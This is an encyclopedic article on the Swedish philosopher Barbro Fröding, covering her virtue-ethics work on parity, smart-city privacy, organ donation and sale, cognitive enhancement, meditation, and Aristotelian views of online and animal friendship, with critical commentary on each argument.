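# Barbro Fröding: career and work on virtue ethics, enhancement, friendship and AI

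## Career at KTH and Oxford, and the approach behind the work

Barbro Fröding is a philosopher at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. She works in applied ethics, the part of moral philosophy that deals with practical questions, and has written about organ donation, the enhancement of memory and attention, online friendship, surveillance in cities and artificial intelligence. Most of this work draws on virtue ethics, especially Aristotle's version. Virtue ethics is a family of moral theories that start from good character rather than from rules or consequences.

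### Education and posts

According to her KTH profile, Fröding studied French and geography for a year in Nice and political science and English literature for two years at Stockholm University before taking a BA in War Studies and Philosophy at King's College London. She then took an MSc in the Politics of Empire and Post-Imperialism at the London School of Economics. In 2003 she began a doctorate in philosophy at KTH under Sven Ove Hansson and Martin Peterson, and completed it in 2008 with a thesis on virtue ethics and the ownership of biological material. From January to July 2006 she was a visiting student at St Anne's College, Oxford, where she studied ancient and modern virtue ethics with Roger Crisp, a translator of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*.

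Between 2008 and 2010 she held an EU-funded Marie Curie fellowship at the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics and a junior research fellowship at Lincoln College, Oxford. From 2009 to 2012 she was deputy coordinator of ETHENTECH, an EU project on the ethics of neurological implants and human enhancement. She has been a senior researcher at KTH since 2010 and a docent since 2013. Swedish universities give the title of docent to researchers whose scholarship and teaching go well beyond the doctorate. KTH translates it as "associate professor", which may mislead readers used to American academic ranks, because the title certifies competence and is not itself a job. Fröding's position is still senior researcher.

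KTH's publication list, *Publikationer av Barbro Fröding*, has most items up to 2008 under the name B. Björkman, including her doctoral thesis and two articles with Hansson. Her posts on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics are also under Barbro Björkman. The oldest entry in the KTH list is a 2003 report for the Swedish Nuclear Power Inspectorate on how eight government agencies carry out inspections. The newest is a 2026 article, written with several colleagues, on introducing medical technologies in places with few resources.

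### Virtue ethics in outline

Suppose a friend asks what you think of her speech for a wedding tomorrow, and it is poor. A virtue ethicist asks how an honest and kind person would respond. Some other moral theorists ask whether a rule against lying applies, and others ask which answer would have the best results.

A virtue, on this view, is a settled trait that shapes what people notice and feel as well as what they do. An honest person tells the truth about the speech and is also bothered when people close to her deceive others. One truthful answer is therefore weak evidence of honesty, because someone might give it out of spite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* calls it reckless to credit anyone with a virtue because of a single action, and adds that people have virtues to different degrees and that full virtue is rare.

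Deciding what to tell the friend takes more than good intentions. Perhaps one joke will hurt the groom's mother and can still be cut tonight, while the friend's flat delivery can't be fixed by tomorrow and is best left unmentioned. Seeing this and choosing well takes what Aristotle called practical wisdom. People acquire it, like honesty and other virtues, by habituation, which means repeatedly acting as a virtuous person would. They do so awkwardly at first, perhaps imitating someone they admire, and later readily and even gladly.

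Aristotle thought the virtues were worth developing because they make eudaimonia possible. Eudaimonia is his word for a flourishing human life, by which he meant a life that goes well as a whole, not a pleasant mood. For example, someone whose friends can trust her to tell them when a speech is bad can have friendships that a flatterer cannot.

Fröding and Peterson took up an awkward question that this attractive picture raises whenever a virtuous person can choose among several good actions.

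### The collaboration with Martin Peterson

Peterson, once her supervisor, became her most frequent co-author. His curriculum vitae, Southern Methodist University's *Martin Peterson*, lists a doctorate from KTH in 2003, a later teaching post at Eindhoven University of Technology, a chair in engineering ethics at Texas A&M University from 2014, and a chair in the ethics of artificial intelligence in Dallas from 2026. His fields include decision theory, the formal study of rational choice.

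KTH lists nine pieces that the two have published together, the first in 2011 and the latest in 2025. Five are about friendship or love, whether with animals, online or involving AI. The other four are about choice, computer games, organ recipients and privacy. The two published nothing together between a 2015 book chapter and "Friendly AI" in 2021, and all their joint work since then has dealt with digital technology.

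Fröding's work combines virtue ethics with decision theory most clearly in *Virtuous Choice and Parity* (2012). Fröding and Peterson begin with two ideas that virtue ethicists tend to hold together. The first is that when a virtuous person can choose among several actions, some are likely to be more virtuous than others. The second is that once an action is virtuous, it cannot be more virtuous. Aristotle's doctrine of the mean helps explain the second idea's appeal, because if generosity is giving the right amount to the right person, a gift that does so cannot be more generous. The two ideas seem to conflict, since the first allows virtuous actions to differ in degree and the second does not.

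Their solution is parity, a relation between options that the philosopher Ruth Chang has defended in *Hard Choices* and elsewhere. Two options are on a par if they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good.

In an invented example, Anna has one free evening. She can sit with a neighbour whose husband has just died, or help her nephew prepare for an exam that he will probably fail without her. Both would be kind, and neither seems better. The two options seem to be on a par, which is different from being equally good or incomparable. If they were equally good, a slight improvement to one would make it better than the other. But helping the nephew does not seem to become the better choice if his sister joins in and learns something too. Nor do the options look incomparable, since Anna could easily rank an evening with the neighbour above two minutes spent on the nephew's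 spelling. Whichever option she chooses, she acts virtuously, and no better action was available. But the two evenings still differ in value, and she could not simply toss a coin as she might between identical options.

This preserves the claim that nothing ranks above a virtuous action, but weakens the claim that virtuous actions vary in degree, because they can now differ without one ranking above another. That seems right for Anna, whose options call on different sides of her character. It is less convincing when two actions differ only in amount, such as a larger and a smaller gift to the same person. An Aristotelian would do better in that case to return to the doctrine of the mean and ask which gift is the right size.

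Parity itself is also in dispute. Boot (2008), in *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice*, objected that parity leaves a choice no better justified than incomparability does, because if neither option is better, reason still does not determine which to choose. Fröding and Peterson hold that virtue theory can weaken some of the criticisms of parity. A possible reply to Boot is that, although a decision theorist wants a reason for one option over the other, a virtue ethicist may be content with a reason for the action, namely that a virtuous person would do it, and Anna has such a reason either way. Those who want a contrastive reason will remain unsatisfied. They can also turn to rival accounts of hard choices. *Parity versus Ignorance* considers parity alongside three of these: that the options cannot be compared, that it is indeterminate how they compare, and that one is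 better but we cannot know which.

### Research on smart cities

Since 2020, much of Fröding's applied work has concerned the smart city, a loose term for a city that uses sensors, AI and large amounts of data to improve its services. Stockholm aims to be the world's smartest city by 2040. Fröding led a study there in 2020 and 2021 with the city, the Chamber of Commerce and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), as described in KTH's *The ethics project*. Senseable Stockholm Lab, a collaboration between KTH and MIT that the city finances, funded the study.

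KTH's interview with Fröding, *Both technology and ethics are needed in the smart city*, opens with an example from the lab that shows why a city might want a philosopher. Researchers put heat sensors on vehicles to find buildings that leak warmth. The sensors may also pick up the heat patterns of people standing in front of a building, so a harmless energy survey may gather potentially sensitive data that nobody set out to collect. Senseable Stockholm Lab's *Interview with Barbro Fröding* (2021) carried the KTH interview on 3 June.

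For the Swedish report *Rapport från etikprojektet*, Fröding (2021) interviewed six people in key positions on six city projects, from smart streetlights and traffic control to the modernisation of social services. All six had met ethical problems in their work. All were satisfied with their support or knowledge on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, but none felt well supported from outside on ethics. Conversations about ethics were often good, but they depended on who happened to be in the group. The city's strategy had called for a council on privacy and ethics, but the city had not set one up by the autumn of 2020. Six interviewees, whom Fröding chose in close consultation with the city, are a weak basis for general conclusions. She acknowledges the small number and the role of her own interpretation.

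In the most useful part of the report, Fröding gives several reasons why "But I'm following the law!", a reply she kept hearing, is not enough. The law barely covers trust or whether data will entrench old prejudices. A city owes residents more care than a private company might, because it exercises public authority with taxpayers' money and can seldom ask for consent, for example from every cyclist at a crossing. A smart city also needs willing participants, and people will not take part if they feel watched. She recommends a common ethics policy, a council whose rulings build a body of precedent, and workshops for project staff.

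Fröding relies less on virtue ethics here than on the four principles of medical ethics (avoid harm, do good, respect autonomy, be just), which she notes are meant to guide action more readily than classical theories, including virtue ethics. But her advice on training is still partly Aristotelian. She wants project teams to practise ethical reflection together before they get a checklist, because a checklist alone can undermine the work. In the interview she called ethical consideration a competence that people acquire through exercise, which is close to Aristotle's idea of habituation.

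Fröding has had several smaller projects alongside this one. In *Watch out! Cities as data engines*, a short opinion piece on urban big data, Fröding and the MIT researcher Fábio Duarte warn of surveillance, even where the purpose is as good as disease control, and of bias where the underlying data are poor (Duarte and Fröding, 2022). They propose "small data" as an alternative that can yield insights without compromising privacy. Fröding has also worked on ETAPAS, an EU-funded project on disruptive technologies in the public sector, and Digital Futures' *Barbro Fröding* lists her as co-leader of Smart Society, a completed KTH project.

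### Privacy as a value

Peterson and Fröding (2024) later set out the philosophical argument behind this work in *Privacy in a Smart City*, where they ask how much data a city may collect about its residents. They define privacy as a plausibly legitimate claim to freedom from interference, intrusion and control, and autonomy as the ability to govern oneself and make uncoerced decisions.

They start from the premise that privacy is a value to be weighed against other values, not an absolute right. If it were an absolute right, contact tracing in a pandemic would be wrong however many lives it saved. An absolute right would also protect too little, because people can waive it. In a society where everyone knew that the government matched faces in public places with medical records, people would consent to this by walking down the street. No right would have been violated, but something would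 clearly be wrong.

The next premise is that autonomy requires some privacy. A law-abiding person may stop going to the liquor store once cameras record who enters. After the military coup in Myanmar in 2021, the army tracked protesters through their phones, and many citizens kept quiet because they knew it was watching. Peterson and Fröding conclude that a city may never collect data in a way that significantly undermines autonomy, however much the public would benefit. Smaller intrusions are permissible, but only if they promote the collective good.

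Peterson and Fröding consider three cases permissible. Dutch police keep a register of privately owned security cameras, which some 215,000 businesses and 44,000 homeowners had joined by July 2021. The police can ask for footage after a crime but cannot watch live. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Swedish authorities used anonymised phone data to see whether people in Stockholm were staying at home. Stockholm could track phones in the same way to plan fossil-free transport. Peterson and Fröding reject the social credit system in the Chinese city of Rongcheng, where every resident starts with 1,000 points, cameras record good and bad conduct, and a low score can lose someone a job or a school place. They accept that this system might reduce littering, but object that it significantly undermines autonomy.

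Much of this is persuasive, but the argument against rights works only against absolute rights, and Peterson and Fröding expressly set weaker ones aside. Someone who believes in a right to privacy that emergencies can override could accept contact tracing too. Fröding herself had called privacy a fundamental right in the Stockholm report. The link between privacy and autonomy also comes partly from the definitions. If privacy already includes freedom from control, it is not surprising that people without it cannot govern themselves.

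The objection Peterson and Fröding take most seriously is about trust. In a democracy, law-abiding people expect the state not to track their daily activities without their consent. A city that tracks them anyway may lose their trust even if the data are anonymous and nobody's choices change, and without that trust the smart city fails by its own standards. Peterson and Fröding answer that the city can announce in advance what it collects and why, in language non-experts understand, and use the data only for that purpose.

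That helps, but telling people is a weak substitute for asking them, and the Swedish phone study offered no way to opt out. The reply also depends on the city keeping its word. Peterson and Fröding assume a trustworthy authority in all three of their cases, but their own Dutch example casts doubt on that assumption. The law allows police to store images for 28 days, and the reported average for public cameras was 38. Their test also takes policies one at a time. Some of the officials Fröding interviewed in 2020 were already wondering what would happen once the city's systems held far more data and users began to combine them in unforeseen ways. Ten minor intrusions may together amount to a significant one, and a city that judged each separately would have had no reason to refuse any of them.

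## Virtue ethics in medicine: body parts, enhancement and mental training

Fröding's first major subject in philosophy was the ownership of human biological material, such as organs, tissue and cells. KTH's *Dissertations* lists two theses by her on the topic. The first, from 2005, was for the licentiate, a Swedish degree about halfway to a doctorate, and the second was her 2008 doctoral thesis. The doctoral thesis has an introductory essay on Aristotle and five articles. The first two articles are about rights. In the other three, Fröding uses virtue ethics to ask, among other things, what a good person would do with a kidney that someone else needs.

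### Owning a kidney

In 2001 the American surgeon Richard Batista gave a kidney to his wife, Dawnell. She filed for divorce in 2005, and he demanded the kidney back. When that proved impossible, he asked for $1.5 million. Fröding discussed the case in the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *A kidney for a heart* (2009). She expected his claim to fail, but was more interested in what it means to own a kidney.

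People tend to think of ownership as all or nothing, as with a phone or a pair of jeans, but Fröding prefers to see it as a bundle of separate rights and obligations, an idea she takes from the legal theorist Felix Cohen. Another legal theorist, Tony Honoré, listed eleven components of full ownership, including the rights to possess a thing, use it, manage it and draw income from it. Society can combine such components differently for different people. Asking whether Batista "really" owned his kidney therefore adds little to saying which rights he had. Before the operation, he could decide whether surgeons removed it, but he could not legally sell it. Once it was in his wife's body, he had no right to possess it.

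Fröding and Sven Ove Hansson had defended this approach in *Bodily Rights and Property Rights* (2006). They hold that the moral question is which rights someone should have over a given tissue or organ, and that whether those rights amount to "property" is a matter of terminology. In a 2007 article, Fröding asked which differences between kinds of bodily material might justify different rights. One plausibly relevant difference is that the body replaces lost blood but not a lost kidney.

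The approach clears up a common confusion between control over body parts and a right to earn money from them. Many people oppose property in the body because they fear a trade in body parts. Quigley (2014) argued in *Propertisation and Commercialisation* that such objections generally conflate the two. A patient could have the power to stop a laboratory from using her cells without being allowed to sell them.

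But the bundle approach does not settle who should have which rights. On Cohen's view, society may choose whatever system of property best promotes social goods. If a regulated market in kidneys would save many lives, that looks like a reason to add a right to income to the bundle, so Fröding needs a reason from outside the bundle approach to exclude that right.

### Giving and selling

Björkman (2005) draws on virtue ethics in *Why We Are Not Allowed to Sell That Which We Are Encouraged to Donate*. She starts from the fact that people die waiting for transplants. Unless artificial organs or stem cells solve the problem, she sees three options: increase voluntary donation, compel access to organs through government policy, or open a commercial market.

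The puzzle in her title is why society praises people who give away a kidney but forbids them to sell one, when the surgery, the risk to the donor and the benefit to the patient may be the same.

Fröding argues that donating a body part brings a person closer to flourishing, while selling one does not. Someone who looks only at the results would miss this difference, but an Aristotelian also cares about why people act and how their actions affect their character.

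Not every seller is greedy, though. A mother might sell a kidney to pay for her daughter's operation, and it is hard to see why this would do less for her character than giving one to a stranger. Payment does not always spoil a motive either, since a paid nurse can be kind. Even if selling a kidney were always bad for the seller's character, a ban would need further argument, since stinginess is also bad for character and is legal.

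Wilkinson and Garrard (1996) had offered a different solution in *Bodily integrity and the sale of human organs*. They argue that removing a healthy organ violates the integrity of the body whether or not anyone pays for it. When the organ is a gift, other goods, chiefly the donor's extreme altruism, typically outweigh the violation. This account has the advantage of explaining why people may feel uneasy about the operation itself. But it also relies on the donor's altruism, so the mother is a problem for it too.

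In her thesis, Fröding argues that a virtuous person does not have to donate a kidney, even to a close relative, however good donating may be for the giver. Virtues such as generosity and justice seem to be only about other people, but she argues that they also require a person to treat herself well. She concludes that donating to a relative is noble but supererogatory, meaning that it goes beyond what morality requires, and that refusing is not wrong.

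This conclusion is humane, and it gives potential donors an answer to relatives who press them. It is harder to reconcile with Fröding's later claim, in her work with Peterson, that nothing ranks above a virtuous action. If donating is nobler than refusing, the woman who refuses seems to have done only the second-best thing. But if the two are on a par, it is unclear why the donor deserves special praise.

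### The argument for cognitive enhancement

These articles are about what a virtuous person would do. Fröding then turned to whether most people can become virtuous at all, and whether medicine and technology could help them. Cognitive enhancement means improving the memory, attention or other mental capacities of healthy people by drugs, devices or training. Many people assume that virtue ethicists must oppose it, because it looks like a shortcut. Fröding (2010), in *Cognitive Enhancement, Virtue Ethics and the Good Life*, argued that they should welcome some of it. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

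1. The good life is the virtuous life. It takes moral virtues, such as courage and generosity, and epistemic virtues, such as open-mindedness and intellectual honesty, which make someone good at forming and revising beliefs.
2. Most people have biological limits that stop them from fully acquiring these virtues, however hard they try.
3. Some safe and voluntary enhancements could ease those limits enough for habituation to begin.
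4. Enhancement cannot replace habituation, which is itself part of the good life.

She concludes that most people would do best to combine enhancement with practice in the virtues.

Fröding developed these ideas in a short book, *Virtue Ethics and Human Enhancement* (2013). It starts with the good life and the biological obstacles to it, then covers Aristotle's virtues, the capacities that would be useful, criticisms of virtue ethics and finally methods of enhancement. Emily Trancik, reviewing it for Doody's in March 2013, thought it laid a foundation for future discussion and best suited readers new to Aristotelian ethics. Fröding returned to the topic in a 2020 chapter for *The Oxford Handbook of Philosophy of Technology*.

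She takes the first premise from Aristotle and does not defend it in the article. For the second she cites a good deal of psychology and neuroscience, which finds that people jump to conclusions, trust unreliable sources and control their impulses poorly. They are worse at telling when a spouse or close friend is lying than when a stranger is. Hypnosis, hormones and magnetic stimulation of the brain can all alter their judgements. Her example of misplaced trust is the thousands of parents who refused the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine because they feared a link to autism.

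The research shows that people often reason badly, but it is much weaker evidence that biology is the main cause. Fröding partly acknowledges this when she calls for more research on how biology and environment interact. The vaccine scare, for example, began with a paper in a leading medical journal, and honest research and better reporting could have prevented it without biological enhancement.

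Some of the evidence also fits the proposed remedy poorly, because it involves failures to help that a better memory would not have prevented. Fröding cites critics who doubt that people have stable character traits at all. One study in this debate is a 1973 experiment by Darley and Batson, in which seminary students passed a man slumped in a doorway on their way to give a talk. Help was offered by 63% of the students with time to spare and 10% of those running late.

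### Would enhanced people be better people?

The third premise faces a similar difficulty. Fröding mentions drugs that some healthy people already take, such as Ritalin, which treats attention disorders, and modafinil, which treats excessive sleepiness. Maslen, Faulmüller and Savulescu write in *Pharmacological cognitive enhancement* that such drugs can improve capacities such as working memory, but that the effects are modest and appear only under certain conditions. Even a large improvement in working memory would fall far short of impartiality or courage.

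Fröding argues that vice is a kind of irrationality, in reply to the common doubt that cleverer people would be morally better. Vicious people have mistaken beliefs about the good life, so they enjoy the wrong things and fail to flourish. If enhancement made people less biased and more objective, she would expect them to understand virtue better and commit themselves to it. They might also notice more of what matters in a situation, deliberate better and feel less tempted.

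This is plausible for an enhancement that reduces bias, if one can be found. It is less plausible for memory, since someone with a better memory may remember all his friends' birthdays but also every quarrel he has had with them. Aristotle distinguished practical wisdom from cleverness, which is the ability to achieve whatever goals one has. A drug that sharpens someone's thinking may only make him cleverer. A greedy person is mistaken about what is worth wanting, and he could go on making that mistake even with an excellent memory.

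So the same capacities can serve vice. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu warned that enhancement by drugs or genetic engineering would speed up science and so give a morally corrupt minority new ways to cause great harm. Fenton replied in *The perils of failing to enhance* that the same progress could allow us to improve human beings morally. That may be true, but the new ways to cause harm could arrive before the moral improvements.

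Fröding would rely on the virtues to prevent misuse. Someone with good judgement will choose enhancements wisely and use them well, and exercising that judgement will strengthen their commitment to virtue. But by Fröding's own argument, many people need enhancement before they can start developing the virtues, so they cannot yet rely on the virtues to choose an enhancement.

Aristotle suggests a solution in a passage that Fröding quotes for another purpose. He says the young need good laws and a good upbringing because they do not at first enjoy living temperately. Children do not choose their first lessons in honesty, and doctors or public agencies could likewise decide which enhancements are suitable for beginners.

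Prompted by a proposal from Savulescu and Anders Sandberg to strengthen human love by biological means, Fröding describes experiments on prairie voles, small rodents that usually form lasting pairs. Changing the males' levels of the hormone vasopressin affected how strongly they bonded with their partners, but males with more of it also became more possessive and aggressive. Enhancing human love this way would not be easy, since a treatment that made a husband more devoted might also make him more jealous.

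### Is the virtue still one's own?

Another worry is that a virtue acquired with the help of a drug does not really belong to the person. The philosopher Michael Sandel has criticised enhancement for eroding effort and human agency. Fröding thinks her proposal escapes this criticism because the drug only brings people to a starting point. They still have to practise the virtues willingly, with pleasure and for their own sake.

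Suppose Omar keeps interrupting people because he cannot hold a long explanation in his head. A drug helps him follow what they say, and after a year of practice he has become a patient listener. His patience seems his own, much as a student's knowledge is her own even if she needed glasses to read the books. But if he stops taking the drug and is as impatient as before, even in conversations he can easily follow, it is doubtful that he ever had the virtue, which is supposed to be a settled trait. Fröding's reply works best for enhancements that people can eventually do without.

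She concedes in a note that very advanced enhancement of the emotions might achieve the same results as habituation and even mimic the experience of going through it. But she limits her claims to the cognitive enhancements that exist now or may exist in the foreseeable future. The fourth premise, that enhancement cannot replace habituation, is therefore partly a claim about current technology.

Trujillo (2018), in *From Taquería to Medical School*, makes an Aristotelian case for enhancement through a single example. Juan Carlos is an immigrant to the United States who works to support his family, studies at a community college and cares for his ill daughter. Trujillo argues that he may use a safe and legal enhancement if it can bring him closer to flourishing. This argument is persuasive, but it supports a more modest conclusion than Fröding's. Juan Carlos already seems generous and hard-working,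 but he lacks the energy and time to act on these virtues. Fröding claims that some people need enhancement to become virtuous.

### Meditation and epistemic virtue

Meditation is an enhancement that avoids several of these problems. Fröding wrote *Neuroenhancement* (2015) with Walter Osika, a physician at the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm. It deals mainly with two kinds of meditation, one that trains attention and one that trains compassion. Fröding and Osika argue that such training can change the brain's structure and function. It could make people more compassionate and increase their cognitive flexibility, roughly the ability to switch between ways of thinking. They expect these changes to make epistemic virtues easier to acquire.

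Meditators can't be accused of avoiding effort, and regular practice is already close to habituation. Compassion training also addresses a weakness in the case for drugs, which is that better attention might help a burglar as much as a nurse. Compassion affects what people want to do with their attention.

Experiments can test whether meditation has these effects. Fröding and Osika cite a 2010 study by Zeidan and colleagues, which 63 students started and 49 finished. Some learned mindfulness meditation in four short sessions, and the others spent the same time listening to a recording of *The Hobbit*. Mood improved in both groups, but only the meditators became less tired and anxious, and they also improved on tests that included working memory. These are considerable benefits for four sessions, and the study was small.

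Later evidence is less encouraging. In 2022 Whitfield and colleagues reviewed 56 randomised studies of mindfulness programmes, with 2,931 adults. They found a small average benefit for cognition, about 0.15 standard deviations. The programmes did better than no training, but not better than other activities. In the same year Kral and colleagues found no sign, in two trials with 218 participants, that an eight-week mindfulness course changed brain structure.

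These results weaken the claim that meditation changes brain structure more than they weaken the case for meditation, which could be useful without visibly changing the brain. But the tests also don't measure what Fröding and Osika hope meditation will promote, such as open-mindedness. Someone can do well on a working-memory test and still refuse to listen to people who disagree. To show that meditation promotes open-mindedness, researchers would have to study how meditators treat opposing views.

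### Who should pay for enhancement?

Meditation costs little, but other enhancements may be expensive. Fröding argued that virtue is not in limited supply, so one person's good life takes nothing away from anyone else's. People who used enhancement to become virtuous would gain an advantage only over their own biological limits.

That is true of the virtues, but not of the means. A drug that helps someone deliberate well may also help her beat other candidates for a job. And if only rich people could afford it, the good life would again depend on luck. This was one of the complaints Fröding set out to answer about Aristotle, who seems to have thought that a virtuous person had to be male, free and from a good family.

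Fröding and the medical ethicist Niklas Juth examined public funding as a remedy in *Cognitive Enhancement and the Principle of Need* (2015). The principle of need, one of those used to set priorities in Swedish health care, puts people with greater needs first. They argue that on some interpretations it could justify public spending on cognitive enhancement, even for people whose capacities are normal.

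On one such interpretation, health care should reduce insufficiency by bringing people closer to a level that is good enough. What counts as good enough depends partly on the demands people face. Fröding and Juth think that modern technology and the information society have increased the mental demands on people, and that this has moved the line between treatment and enhancement upwards. They also assume, and find it plausible, that health care has broader aims than curing and relieving disease.

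Maria, for example, has an average memory but cannot keep track of her pension choices, her online tax return and the instructions for her medicines. On this view she may need help although there is nothing wrong with her. That help need not be enhancement, because the authorities could instead simplify the forms, which would help everyone at once and have no side effects.

Even if only enhancement would help Maria, a hospital following the principle of need would compare her with its other patients, and someone waiting for a kidney has a far greater need. While such patients are waiting, the principle may allow public spending on enhancement in theory but give hospitals little reason for it.

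## What counts as friendship: online friends, animals and letters written by AI

Aristotle thought that friends help people become virtuous, and he gave friendship two of the ten books of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Fröding and Peterson have used his account to ask how much an online friendship is worth. They have also written about friendship with animals and, in 2025, about love letters written by AI.

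### Aristotle's three kinds of friendship

Aristotle's word *philia* covers more than the English word "friendship". It includes the ties between relatives, fellow citizens and business contacts, and even between a customer and the local cobbler. Fröding and Peterson follow him in distinguishing three kinds of friendship by what the friends value in each other. Some friends admire each other's character, some enjoy each other's company, and some find each other useful.

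These often overlap. A man you admire may also be funny and able to get you good seats at the opera. But in the best friendships you enjoy his company because you love him, and your love doesn't depend on the opera seats. Such friendships also tend to last, since a good character is more stable than wealth or looks.

Friends of this kind help each other become better people, partly by giving each other self-knowledge. People see others' actions more clearly than their own. A good friend is enough like you that you can learn about yourself by watching her, and separate enough that you can see her objectively. Because people change, they need to maintain their friendships to keep their self-knowledge up to date.

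### The case against purely online friendship

Philosophers were already debating online friendship when Fröding and Peterson took it up. Cocking and Matthews claimed in 2000 that close friendship is psychologically impossible in a purely virtual setting. Briggle replied in 2008 that the distance and slower pace of the internet can make online friendships as close as offline ones, or closer.

The title of Fröding and Peterson's 2012 article, which KTH lists as *Why virtual friendship is no genuine friendship*, is easy to misread. They accept that virtual friendship is possible and counts as friendship of some kind, but argue that it is less valuable because it falls short of the friendship Aristotle thought best. By virtual friendship they mean an online friendship between people who seldom or never meet in person. They don't object to people who meet online and later have dinner, or to old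 friends who keep in touch on Facebook.

On their reading of Aristotle, which they present as a possible one and not as the only correct one, the best kind of friendship has three conditions:

1. The friends are adults of equal standing, and both recognise the friendship.
2. They spend time together, above all in *theoria*, the contemplation that virtuous friends share.
3. They love and admire each other for the virtues they see in each other.

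Fröding and Peterson grant that online friends can meet the condition of mutual recognition, but they are more doubtful about theoria. The word suggests lofty discussion, which people can have online, but Fröding and Peterson think it should also include humble subjects. They cite Aristotle's story about the philosopher Heraclitus, whose visitors hesitated when they found him warming himself by the oven. He told them to come in, because there were gods there too.

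Friends who spend time together in person run into situations neither of them planned, which gives them more to think about. Online friends can wait until they are rested, cheerful and alone before they talk. Fröding and Peterson concede that this problem comes from the technology of the time and that better technology might solve it, and to a large extent it has. Two friends can now leave a video call running while one cooks and the other complains about work, so they share unplanned moments too.

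Their main argument is that you can admire a friend for her virtues only if you know what she is like, and the internet gives her a great deal of control over what you know. People who aspire to virtue would not be tempted to lie, but even an honest person can choose when to write, how, and for how long, and may leave out her difficult sides without meaning to. You then have an incomplete picture of her and don't realize it, so you love only parts of her.

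Fröding and Peterson illustrate this with Alice and Betty, who met online, chat almost every day and have exchanged secrets and holiday pictures. Alice notices that Betty is never available on Wednesday and Friday afternoons, and when she asks why, Betty becomes evasive and snappy. One Wednesday Alice goes to the local pool and sees Betty with a physiotherapist. A traffic accident left Betty with a painful impairment that keeps her away from bars and clubs. She had hidden it because she did not want Alice to think of her as different.

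Fröding and Peterson find Betty's silence understandable. But they conclude that, regardless of what Alice would have thought of the truth, the friendship was not of the best kind because her love and admiration were based on incomplete information.

### Do people hide less in person?

The example does not quite support this conclusion. Alice was supposed to love Betty for her virtues, and if she admires Betty for being kind and funny, learning about the injury at the pool does not show that she was wrong. She may even come to admire Betty's courage too. Her picture of Betty was incomplete, but the part that mattered for her admiration may have been accurate.

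Fröding and Peterson also say that withholding relevant information is itself vicious. This seems too harsh on Betty, who may not have been ready to talk about the accident. Fröding had argued in her doctoral thesis that the virtues require people to treat themselves well, and putting off a painful subject can be a way of doing so.

People also hide important things from friends they see in person. A man may have lunch with the same colleague for ten years without mentioning his panic attacks or his debts. If the best friendship requires that neither friend withholds anything important, very few friendships of any sort will qualify. Aristotle would have accepted this, since he thought such friendships were rare because virtuous people are rare. But if nearly every friendship fails this standard, the standard gives no particular reason to worry about online ones.

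Fröding and Peterson could make the weaker claim that people control what others see of them more easily online than in person. This is plausible, and it is all they need to show that virtual friendship tends to be less valuable. But it is a claim about what usually happens, so evidence could count against it and there can be exceptions. Two penpals who have written to each other frankly for thirty years chose every word they sent, yet they may know each other better than the two colleagues do.

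Kaliarnta (2016), in *Using Aristotle's theory of friendship to classify online friendships*, gives several reasons to think the internet makes it harder to pose as someone else. A teenager who claims on Facebook to love Jane Austen will soon be challenged by friends who know she has never opened one of the novels. Kaliarnta also draws on an eight-year study of American teenagers by the researcher danah boyd, in which 16-year-old Michael saw no need to put accurate information in his profile because his friends would know he was joking.

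These examples involve people who also know each other offline, so they don't challenge Fröding and Peterson's claim about purely online friends. Kaliarnta makes another point that does apply to such friends, quoting the philosopher Alexis Elder's 2014 observation that online conversations leave "digital 'paper trails'". If someone tells you one thing about a social issue but has posted the opposite on his Facebook page, you can find out.

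A trail of this kind is good for spotting contradictions but not omissions. It would not have helped Alice, because Betty presumably posted nothing about her accident. But it can reveal things people keep quiet about in person. In another of Kaliarnta's examples, you meet a pleasant, funny man at a painting group, add him on Facebook and discover that his page is full of sexist and homophobic posts.

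McFall, one of the philosophers Kaliarnta criticises, gives a better argument for meeting in person. Even an honest friend who tells you about her day gives you her interpretation of it, but if you are with her, you can see for yourself. For example, Betty might sincerely describe herself as patient, while anyone who had watched her with a slow waiter would know that she isn't. This fits Aristotle's idea that we see others more clearly than ourselves.

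This argument does not rule out every online friendship, because people also do things together online. Someone who has played in the same online team as Betty for two years has seen how she treats a beginner who loses them the match. Elder defends social media on similar grounds. Aristotle held that friends should share their lives, which for human beings means sharing conversation and thought, not grazing in the same field like cattle. Elder argues that much of what is valuable in a shared life, including reasoning together, play and the exchange of ideas, is also possible online.

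This seems right, though an online friend who can reason with you about your mother's illness still cannot drive you to the hospital. Fröding and Peterson say little about such practical help, but the need for it may be a better reason to want friends nearby than the risk of misjudging friends you know only online.

### Honest usefulness and false compliments

A friendship can fall short of the best kind and still be worth having. Fröding and Peterson compare two more of Alice's online friends. Claudia, like Alice, is a lawyer. They met on LinkedIn, and each has recommended the other to clients. Daniella talks to Alice about gardening on Facebook several times a week and praises the pictures of her garden. The compliments delight Alice, but Daniella gives them only to get gardening tips, which have greatly improved Daniella's own garden.

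Fröding and Peterson think the friendship with Claudia has some value, because it is useful to both women and neither is mistaken about it. The friendship with Daniella has none and may harm Alice. They compare it to questionable alternative medicine, which can be toxic and can also keep patients away from treatments that work. Alice may feel betrayed when she finds out, and she has spent evenings on Daniella that she could have spent making real friends.

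This account of what is wrong with Daniella is persuasive. Aristotle was just as severe, and thought that people who pretend to love someone for their character deserve more blame than counterfeiters. But Daniella could have paid the same compliments in person, and Claudia is an online friend too. The cases show that honesty about the nature of a friendship matters, but not that the internet is to blame when it is missing.

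Fröding and Peterson nevertheless think that professional networks can support lesser friendships but social networks cannot, because some users of social networks come to believe that they are making genuine friends. This distinction is too sweeping, and it would be better to judge each friendship separately. Plenty of people on LinkedIn feign warmth towards someone who might hire them, while two gardeners on Facebook who enjoy swapping pictures and expect nothing more seem to have just what Aristotle meant by a friendship of pleasure.

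### Animals and computer games

Fröding and Peterson had already written about friendship with animals. KTH lists *Animal Ethics Based on Friendship* and a short reply to the philosopher Mark Rowlands, both published in the *Journal of Animal Ethics* in 2011.

The three conditions in the 2012 article rule out the best kind of friendship with an animal, since the friends must be adult humans of equal standing. Aristotle's other kinds of friendship, which are based on usefulness or pleasure, do not require friends to admire each other's character. A shepherd and his dog are useful to each other and may enjoy each other's company. But Aristotle also thought that friends must know that they wish each other well, and it is hard to say whether a dog that is plainly fond of the shepherd knows that he wishes it well.

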